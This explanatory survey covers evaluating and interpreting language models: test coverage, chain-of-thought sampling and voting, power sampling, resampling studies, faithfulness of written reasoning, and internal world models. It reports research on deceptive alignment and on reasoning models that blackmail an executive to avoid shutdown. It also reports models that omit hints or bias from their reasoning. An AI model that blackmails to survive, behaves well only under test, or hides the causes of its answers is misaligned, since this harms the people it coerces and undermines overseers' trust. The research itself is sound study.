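A rate measured in a test applies to the test's contexts. If a share f of real use involves contexts unlike any in the test, the overall rate is

(1 − f) × (rate in tested contexts) + f × (rate in other contexts)

The test provides no direct evidence about the rate in untested contexts. Suppose the behaviour never occurs in 1,000 samples, which puts an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate in tested contexts, and 2% of use falls outside those contexts. The overall rate could then be as high as 2.3%, since the behaviour could occur every time in the untested contexts. More samples from the same test could never bring that limit below 2%.

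If the test covers every kind of context but in the wrong proportions, developers can correct the result by weighting each kind by its share of real use. They can estimate those shares from past conversations or a small trial release, though people may start using the model in new ways. Attackers are harder to account for because they look for the contexts where the rate is highest and adapt to the developers' fixes.

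A prompt can also contain clues that it is a test, such as an invented company name or a tidy multiple-choice format. The next-token distribution depends on the whole context, so these clues can change the response, just as they can shift the weights on personas. If a model behaves badly in 1 of 1,000 ordinary contexts but never in contexts with such clues, a test whose prompts all contain them will find a rate of zero, however many prompts it uses. Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme version called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs of whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is.

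One proposal is to test a model on a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every context that could arise in real use at least a small probability. Bad behaviour in ordinary use would then have some probability in the test too, and a method for estimating very low probabilities might detect it. This would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident on one of the many strange inputs, and estimation methods that work for long responses from large models.

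Jones and colleagues propose that developers keep measuring after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and updating the forecast as it changes. This would reduce the gap between testing and use but leave developers less time to act on a warning.

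## How is written reasoning modelled, and does it show how the answer was reached?

Repeated sampling usually treats each response as a single outcome. But many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and very different steps can lead to the same answer. Researchers model this written reasoning, also called chain of thought, as a latent variable z between the question x and the answer a:

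p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes the chain z, and the second is the probability that it then gives the answer a. The formula follows from the chain rule, so it is exact for any model that writes a chain and then an answer. Unlike a persona, the chain can be read directly on every run. It is latent only in the sense that we sum over possible chains to calculate the probability of an answer.

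### Several chains, one answer

Suppose a question asks what three £6 tickets cost with £3 off the order, and a model has three ways of working it out:

| Chain | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes £3 off each ticket | 0.4 | £9 |
| Adds up the tickets, then subtracts £3 | 0.3 | £15 |
| Charges full price for two tickets and £3 for the third | 0.3 | £15 |

The most likely chain ends in the wrong answer, £9, but the right answer is more likely overall, with a total probability of 0.6, because two chains lead to it. In a real model, any single chain of a thousand tokens has a tiny probability, so the way to measure how likely an answer is is to add up the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it.

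An exact next-token probability already includes a sum over everything that might follow. Nicolini argues in *From zero-shot decoding to grand-canonical reasoning* that a network can only approximate this sum, and that writing out steps can help because a hard problem may need a better approximation than one pass through the network can give. Each written step leaves a smaller problem for the next pass. But these chains of steps also add probability to wrong answers. Nicolini shows that reasoning helps only if the right answer gains proportionally more from its chains than wrong answers gain from theirs, and the mathematics does not guarantee this.

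### Voting over chains

In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed estimating the sum with a method they called self-consistency. A program samples several chains for the same question, compares only their final answers, and returns the most common one. The share of chains that end in a given answer estimates that answer's total probability p. With K independent chains, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/K, so 25 chains give a standard error of about 0.10 when p is 0.6.

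In the ticket example, one chain is right 60% of the time. A vote over five chains is right 68% of the time, rising to 85% with 25 chains and 98% with 101. But if the probabilities were reversed, with 0.6 on the wrong answer, £9, a vote over 101 chains would be right only 2% of the time. Voting finds the answer that the model reaches most often, which may be wrong.

### Training on chains that succeed

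Post-training can raise the probability of the chains that lead to right answers. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each chain once the right answer a* is known:

p(z | x, a*) = p(z | x) × p(a* | x, z) / p(a* | x)

For the tickets, this gives each of the two successful chains a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 0. Developers can approximate these weights by sampling many chains, discarding those that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tuning the model on the rest. Eric Zelikman and colleagues used such a method in 2022, and Du Phan and colleagues (2023) derived one directly from the latent-variable formula.

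Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes a smaller change. With a reward of 1 for £15, 0 for £9 and a coefficient β of 0.5, the best distribution gives £15 a probability of 0.92, up from 0.6. Both methods reward a chain for its answer, so they would also raise the probability of a fourth chain that reached £15 through two mistakes that cancelled out.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

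Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning is available without training. They raised the probability of each whole response to a power α and rescaled the results, which differs from lowering the temperature token by token. This can help when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer but less likely than all the wrong answers combined. If one correct response has probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each, setting α to 4 raises the correct response's probability to 0.92.

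Nobody can rescale over all possible responses, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant. The program writes a draft, picks a random position and regenerates the text from there. It always accepts the new version if the ratio below is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio:

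(p(new) / p(old))^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old)

Here q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. If the program regenerates text at temperature 1 and the two versions have the same length, the ratio simplifies to (p(new)/p(old))^(α − 1). With α at 4, the program would then have a one in eight chance of accepting a new version that is half as likely as the old one. Karan and Du set α to 4, regenerated text at temperature 0.25, and built up each response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten such steps per block. They estimate that their method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on competition mathematics problems.

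Some of their results, as percentages of problems solved with one response, were:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
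| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, which helps explain why sharpened sampling did better on programming. For Phi-3.5-mini, that training barely improved mathematics and made programming worse, so it was a weak comparison. Low temperature alone also accounts for much of the improvement from sharpened sampling, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on mathematics.

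Later work reduced the computation this method needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to produce sharpened responses directly, which raised accuracy on the same mathematics test by up to 23.0 points.

But it is doubtful that the sharpened distribution itself explains the gains. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers don't reach it with realistic amounts of computing. One method keeps 64 partial responses at a time, but by the end of a run these had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simpler method, which repeatedly kept and copied the most likely partial responses, achieved most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the sharpened distribution, which is the best distribution for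 a reward of β(α − 1) ln p(y | x). This rewards responses to which the base model already gives a high probability. The trained models came much closer to the target than the samplers had, but accuracy improved only for some models and tasks.

Sharpening can also make voting worse. In the ticket example, the fourth power changes the chains' probabilities from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19. The right answer falls from 0.6 to 0.39 and loses the vote, because the power is applied to each chain before the chains' probabilities are added. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in real models. Voting over sharpened responses instead of ordinary ones lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. Sometimes the right answer gained probability but the most probable wrong answer gained more.

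### A few tokens that redirect the chain

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the base model's distribution, sharpened sampling should match it on hard problems too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of them per attempt, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. Sharpened sampling did not consistently beat ordinary sampling, and more of its responses got stuck in repetition or never reached a final answer.

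The researchers then ran both models side by side. Where the models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token; otherwise, they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, a rise equal to 90.5% of the full gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

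A small share of tokens can have a large effect because each one becomes part of the context for every later token. Responses with the borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Zhang and colleagues found that combining the two models solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so the combination kept more of the base model's variety.

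### Reasoning as a program with random parts

The latent-variable formula has one chain and one answer, but a system can involve more pieces of text, such as a checker's verdict or a tool's output. In 2022 David Dohan and colleagues described such systems as language model cascades. A cascade is a probabilistic program, which means that some of its variables take random values. In a cascade these values are strings, and a language model supplies their probabilities.

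For example, suppose a second model checks the ticket calculation. It approves a correct chain with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. An approval raises the probability of £15 from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 0.82. The checker's verdict is one more variable, and Bayes' rule applies to it in the same way as to the others.

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea within a single piece of code. A model answers a question by writing a short program and running it. The researchers turn the program's digits and operators into random variables, using the next-token probabilities the network computed while writing it. In their example, the task is to add the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime, and the model writes "return 0 + 2". If the network also gave some probability to "2" in place of the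 0, resampling that digit can produce the correct program without running the network again.

Adding five variants of each program and using a verifier to score the candidates raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.7% to 84.8%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model's from 24.9% to 28.5%. Part of this gain comes from having six candidates instead of one, but the extra five took almost no extra computation to produce.

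The variants follow the model's own distribution only if later tokens don't depend on the ones that changed. Garg and colleagues state this assumption, but it is often false. This matters less in code, because running the altered program recalculates everything that depends on the new digit. Nothing updates the later text in ordinary prose, so if a chain states the year as 2021 and then names Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state, changing the year to 2024 leaves the wrong name in place. A researcher has to let the model rewrite everything after the change to find out what effect it would have had.

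### Changing a token or a sentence

Since the model computes each next token from the whole context, a researcher can replace part of its written reasoning, let it continue many times, and compare the distribution of answers with the distribution from the original text. A difference between the two is an effect of the replacement.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this for single tokens. They had GPT-3.5 write one greedy response to each question. At every position, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. This required about a million tokens per question, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

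They found that the distribution of answers often stayed stable for a long stretch and then changed suddenly. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when the model wrote the name Mia Sara and nearly all the probability moved to that wrong answer. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". The share of questions with at least one sudden change ranged from 0% on a task about coin flips to 63% on one about joining the last letters of names.

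These results also show that an estimate of the model's confidence depends on where in the response it is made. For the response about the actress, the estimate is about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last. The final estimate depends on everything the model has already written, including its mistake. With few continuations, random variation can look like a fork. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with 1,000 continuations per position, the curves become smooth almost everywhere except at a few real forks.

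In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied sentences instead of tokens, and replaced GPT-3.5 with a model trained to reason, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They then compared the answers, using only replacements that differed in meaning from the original.

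Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. But calculations have the largest effect under an older method, which stops the chain after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation can be necessary for the answer but already settled by an earlier plan, so if someone removes it, the model will usually do it again.

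In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this tendency to repeat removed content by regenerating until a sentence's content no longer appeared later in the chain, and counting the attempts this took. They applied the method to a test scenario in which reasoning models threaten to expose an executive's affair. The chains contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appear to state a motive.

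In all four models tested, sentences stating a wish to survive were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the threat had larger effects. This is good evidence that the written statements about survival did not drive the blackmail. The prompt's mention of a shutdown could still have affected the response in some other way.

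Macar and colleagues also compared ways of editing a chain by inserting sentences that raised doubts or ethical objections. The rate of blackmail hardly changed when they wrote these sentences by hand or copied them from another chain. It changed much more when they used sentences the model had generated at that point, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. The network has no separate record of who wrote a sentence, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the surrounding text. Experiments with artificial edits may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its own reasoning.

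### An effect on the answer is not an explanation

Resampling measures what happens after a sentence. It doesn't reveal why the model wrote the sentence in the first place. A hint h in the prompt makes the difference clear:

p(a | x, h) = Σ_z p(z | x, h) × p(a | x, h, z)

The hint can change which chains the model tends to write (the first factor) or which answer it gives after a particular chain (the second). Macar and colleagues separated the two using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they found a chain that ended in that answer without mentioning the professor. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the chain, and let the model continue.

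The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, even though the hint was gone. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint therefore worked partly through the text, by slightly changing many decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". The word "Wait", which often introduces a second look, appeared 30% less often in chains with a hint.

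These chains affected the answer but left out one of its causes, and reading a chain more carefully might not reveal the missing cause. Suppose 20% of a model's chains argue for B without the hint and 50% do with it, and the chains arguing for B are the same texts in both cases. No single chain then contains any sign of the hint. The hint changes only how often such chains appear, so a researcher would have to sample with and without it to find its influence.

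### How often do models mention a hint?

Written reasoning is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint or another biasing feature to a question, selecting the cases where the model changes its answer to match, and checking whether the reasoning mentions that feature.

In one experiment from an influential early study, published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A) on a new question and wrote a plausible argument for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks.

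Models trained to reason mention the cue more often, but the rates vary widely. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven kinds of cue. Depending on the kind, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the cue in 0% to 59% of the answers it changed, compared with 0% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported average rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

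*Lie to Me* (2026) found much higher rates: 69.7% overall and 74.8% for DeepSeek R1. But the overall figure rose to 82.6% when a different automatic classifier judged the same kind of evidence. The classifiers disagreed most about hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please the user or to stay consistent. The result also depended on which text the researchers checked. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers.

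Because of these differences in questions, hints and classifiers, the numbers can't be read as a trend over time. Uncorrected rates also include answers that the hint didn't change. In the example where a hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 50%, about two fifths of those answers would have been B anyway. A model that mentioned the hint only when it changed the answer would mention it in about 60% of its B answers. An uncorrected rate of 60% could therefore come from perfectly faithful reasoning, though this can't explain rates close to zero.

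Some influences on a model's answer may be settled before it writes any reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on a model's activations from before the reasoning began. In predicting whether the model would use a hint, the classifiers did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of reasoning.

### Tokens as stored state

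*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking whether written reasoning is a good explanation misunderstands what the reasoning is for. It compares the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helped them continue in the next interval, perhaps in abbreviations or a private code, and would leave out most of the thinking in between.

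If S_k is the text after k steps and M is the network together with the sampler, then

S_{k+1} = S_k followed by M(S_k)

Only the tokens carry information from one step to the next. Software stores some intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute them from the same tokens. In computing, the information a process keeps for its later steps is called its state. Levy and colleagues propose viewing reasoning tokens as state.

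They illustrate the idea with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones. The sixth, for example, is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42. A program that finds it by writing out the sequence needs the earlier numbers, but the list doesn't show the multiplications and additions. A different method could have produced the same list. So a state can be essential to a process without describing it. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would still find 42, but anyone who assumed the written numbers were the ones used in the calculation would misunderstand them.

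This account fits the resampling results, since altering a state should alter what follows. It also fits experiments in which meaningless or irrelevant reasoning text still helps. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. The models could then solve certain problems that they couldn't solve when they had to answer at once. In 2025 Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained models on path-finding problems paired with written search steps from other problems. These models found paths about as well as models trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better.

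Such experiments show that intermediate text can be useful without meaning what it appears to mean. They are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers trained the models on meaningless text. A base model learns from documents in which "the total is 14" is normally followed by text that treats the total as 14, so its training favours using the number in the usual way. There is more reason to suspect a private code after reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, because the reward then doesn't depend on what the steps mean to a human reader.

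### When the answer depends on the written steps

The case for trusting written reasoning is strongest on difficult tasks. If a problem requires more steps than the network can carry out in a single pass, the model has to store intermediate results in text, because it has nowhere else to put them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

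The experiments on path-finding and running totals support the premise, because models got much further on both tasks when they wrote out the steps. The improvement would be hard to explain if the text played no part in the calculation.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how the effect of the text varies with difficulty. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, for example by altering a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Then they counted how often it ended with a wrong answer:

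| Test | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The first row tested changes to numbers and operators, while the other two tested changes to statements, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations. Changing statements in school mathematics led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, while changing numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so in 64.5%. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of change. A second general-purpose model showed the same pattern, but a small model trained to reason followed the altered steps less often, and its results differed less between tests.

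The pattern has more than one possible explanation. A model that only just reaches the right answer is easier to mislead, whether or not it needed the written steps. Artificial edits can also have weaker effects than a model's own sentences, so the 3.9% on school mathematics may underestimate how much the model relies on its text there. Jia and Mu claim only that the text constrains the answer more on harder tasks, not that it reports the computation that produced the answer.

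Even on a hard task, the argument applies only to information the model has to store. A long multiplication needs its partial results, and a monitor that reads the chain has a good chance of finding them if the numbers have their usual meaning. A preference for the professor's answer, or for one applicant's name over another's, takes almost no computation and can slightly influence every step. Macar and colleagues note that when models assess job applications, their reasoning almost never mentions bias based on ethnicity or gender. A chain can therefore include every calculation an answer required and still omit why the model favoured that answer.

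## What do output distributions reveal about the computation inside?

A model's written reasoning and its explanations of its own method are part of its output. Whether they are accurate depends on what the network did to produce them, which can only partly be inferred from the outputs alone.

### Two programs, one distribution

Suppose every text in a corpus consists of 20 random bits, an equals sign and a final digit. The final digit is the parity of the bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For each of the first 20 tokens, an exact predictor gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. It then gives a probability of 1 to the equals sign and, after that, to the correct digit.

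Two different programs could read a string of 20 bits followed by an equals sign and print 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, or 0 otherwise. One stores the answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings in a table and looks up the right one. The other keeps a single bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever a 1 arrives, and prints that bit at the end. Both programs have the same next-token distribution in every context, and therefore the same response distribution, so no amount of sampling can tell them apart.

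Tampering with the two programs can tell them apart. Changing one entry in the table makes the first program get one string wrong, while flipping the second program's memory bit after the tenth token makes it get every string wrong.

We can infer more about the mechanism from outputs if we also know the program's size. A lookup table for 300-bit strings would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a program of ordinary size that is always right on random strings of that length must calculate parity somehow. But we couldn't tell from its outputs alone whether it flips a single bit at each 1, counts all the ones and checks whether the total is even, or splits the string into pieces and combines their parities.

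In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) used outputs to test how much models can work out before they write anything. They gave 18 models problems such as whether 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5. The prompt told the model to answer an unrelated question in another language, such as Italian, if one statement was true and in English if the opposite was true. English was always the wrong choice. The model had to solve the problem before its first word because the reply had to start in the chosen language. GPT-4.5 chose correctly on about 75% of 4,000 items. The models averaged 86.5% in a smaller test where English was always right, so they weren't just switching languages whenever they saw this kind of prompt. Hagendorff and Fabi still couldn't rule out shortcuts, because a rule of thumb that works on these problems produces the same first word as a proper comparison.

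### What an exact predictor has to keep apart

Exact prediction sets a minimum on what a mechanism must keep track of. In the parity corpus, 0 and 1 are equally likely after any four bits, but the mechanism must still distinguish 0110 from 0111, because the same continuation leads to different final digits. Both 0110 and 1010 contain two ones, so any given continuation leads to the same final digit after either, and the mechanism can treat them alike.

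In general, two pasts belong to the same class if they give every possible future the same probability. Computational mechanics, a field that studies the limits of prediction, calls these classes causal states. To predict exactly, a program that reads a text once and keeps only a memory of it must have different memories after pasts in different classes. If two such pasts left it with the same memory, it would make the same predictions after both, whatever came next. The memories must differ even when the next-token distributions are the same, as they are after 0110 and 0111. A program may also make finer distinctions than it needs, as the one with the table does.

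Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such distinctions inside small transformers. They generated training text with hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer knows the rules of the process but not its current state, so the observer holds a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

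η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) × P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here η(i) is the old probability of state i, P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the probability the observer gave to x.

One of their examples repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. The hidden state is the type of digit that comes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has these beliefs:

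| Digits seen | Belief that the next digit is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit | Probability that the next digit is 0 | Probability that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The next-token distribution is the same in all three rows, but the beliefs differ, and the difference shows one token later.

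Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that all possible texts produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on texts left out of the fit, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which text.

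A second process emitted two random bits followed by a third that was 1 if they differed. Many of its 36 possible beliefs share a next-token distribution. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-token distributions much less closely (R² = 0.31). So the network distinguished between pasts even when they led to the same next-token distribution. No single layer contained this information, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activations of all layers.

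A transformer can look back at earlier tokens at every step, so it doesn't have to store a belief as it reads. The researchers also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore tends to produce the geometry, but perfect prediction alone doesn't guarantee it. These processes had three to five hidden states. The researchers expect ordinary language to involve more dimensions of belief than a network has room for, so a language model would have to compress them. They did not test whether the network arrives at its beliefs by anything like Bayesian updating.

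### Legal turns and failed routes

Real models predict well but not perfectly, and a small error rate can hide a large gap in what they have learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet it predicts only legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

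Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each text gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and a third random walks. The models did well on ordinary requests. For example, 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest.

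The researchers proposed two stricter tests based on classes of pasts. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination belong to the same class, because the same continuations are possible after both. The compression test measures how often the model's predictions reflect this, counting a turn as possible if the model gives it a probability above 0.01. The distinction test takes routes that end in different situations and measures how well the model identifies continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The researchers also replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still reached the destination by a valid route.

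| Training routes | Likeliest next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% | Detour at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The figures in the second column are rounded, and no model was perfect. When the researchers drew a map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional slips by a system with the right map.

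In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a network that has learned the true state of a system should easily learn new tasks that depend on that state. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But when they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They searched for a formula to describe these predictions and found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass.

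This is good evidence that the network didn't have Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task, but weaker evidence about how it predicted orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet moved in an ellipse, and a program that fitted ellipses could predict the positions without calculating a force.

The follow-up also tested models of the board game Othello. After being fine-tuned to print the current board, the models often printed a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right next moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that next-token training leads models to group together situations with the same legal next tokens, even when they differ in other ways.

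### Opening up the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the taxi model trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over rides that had reached it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

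To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited it in 200 cases. Each case had two intersections that were one move from the destination, but each required a different move. While the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the second's. The model then chose the right move for the second intersection in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used the directions of random intersections and 0% without the edit. The activations also contained the street connections and a kind of compass that pointed towards the destination. When the researchers removed the compass, the model still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

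Beckmann and colleagues conclude that this model has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its current position. The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their directions overlap. The signal for the current position weakens on long rides that are still far from the destination, which are very rare in training, and the model can then mistake it for another intersection. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, so the next turn is often legal even when the model has the wrong position. This helps explain why checking whether next turns are legal is such a lenient measure.

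The researchers then strengthened the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with frequent detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed it. In every pair, the activations showed that the model had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, so failing the test didn't mean that the model had confused two places.

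These results overturn the 2024 conclusion about the random-walk model's map, but not the finding that its routes break down. All three models chose legal turns almost every time, but only the random-walk model had a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the position at only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained with altered street lengths.

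### Planning a rhyme

An exact next-token probability reflects everything that might follow, but we can't infer from it whether the network has picked out a particular future word. A poet could write the same couplet by choosing a rhyme first and writing towards it, or by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme at the end.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a second model that approximately reproduces Haiku's activations using 30 million interpretable features. They used this model to trace which features influenced which others, then tested their hypotheses by changing activations in Haiku itself.

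Researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the feature for the rhyming sound led to "jaguar" instead.

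The changes also affected the words before the rhyme, which suggests that the model was writing towards its chosen ending. Adding "green" had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The result surprised the researchers, who had set out to show that the model didn't plan (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

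Other models rhyme without planning in this way. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning a word as having an internal representation of it that both causes the model to produce the word later and shapes the text leading up to it. They tested Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In cases a model had got wrong, strengthening such features fivefold made "an" more likely, even in some of the smaller models. But on couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time without shaping the line towards it.

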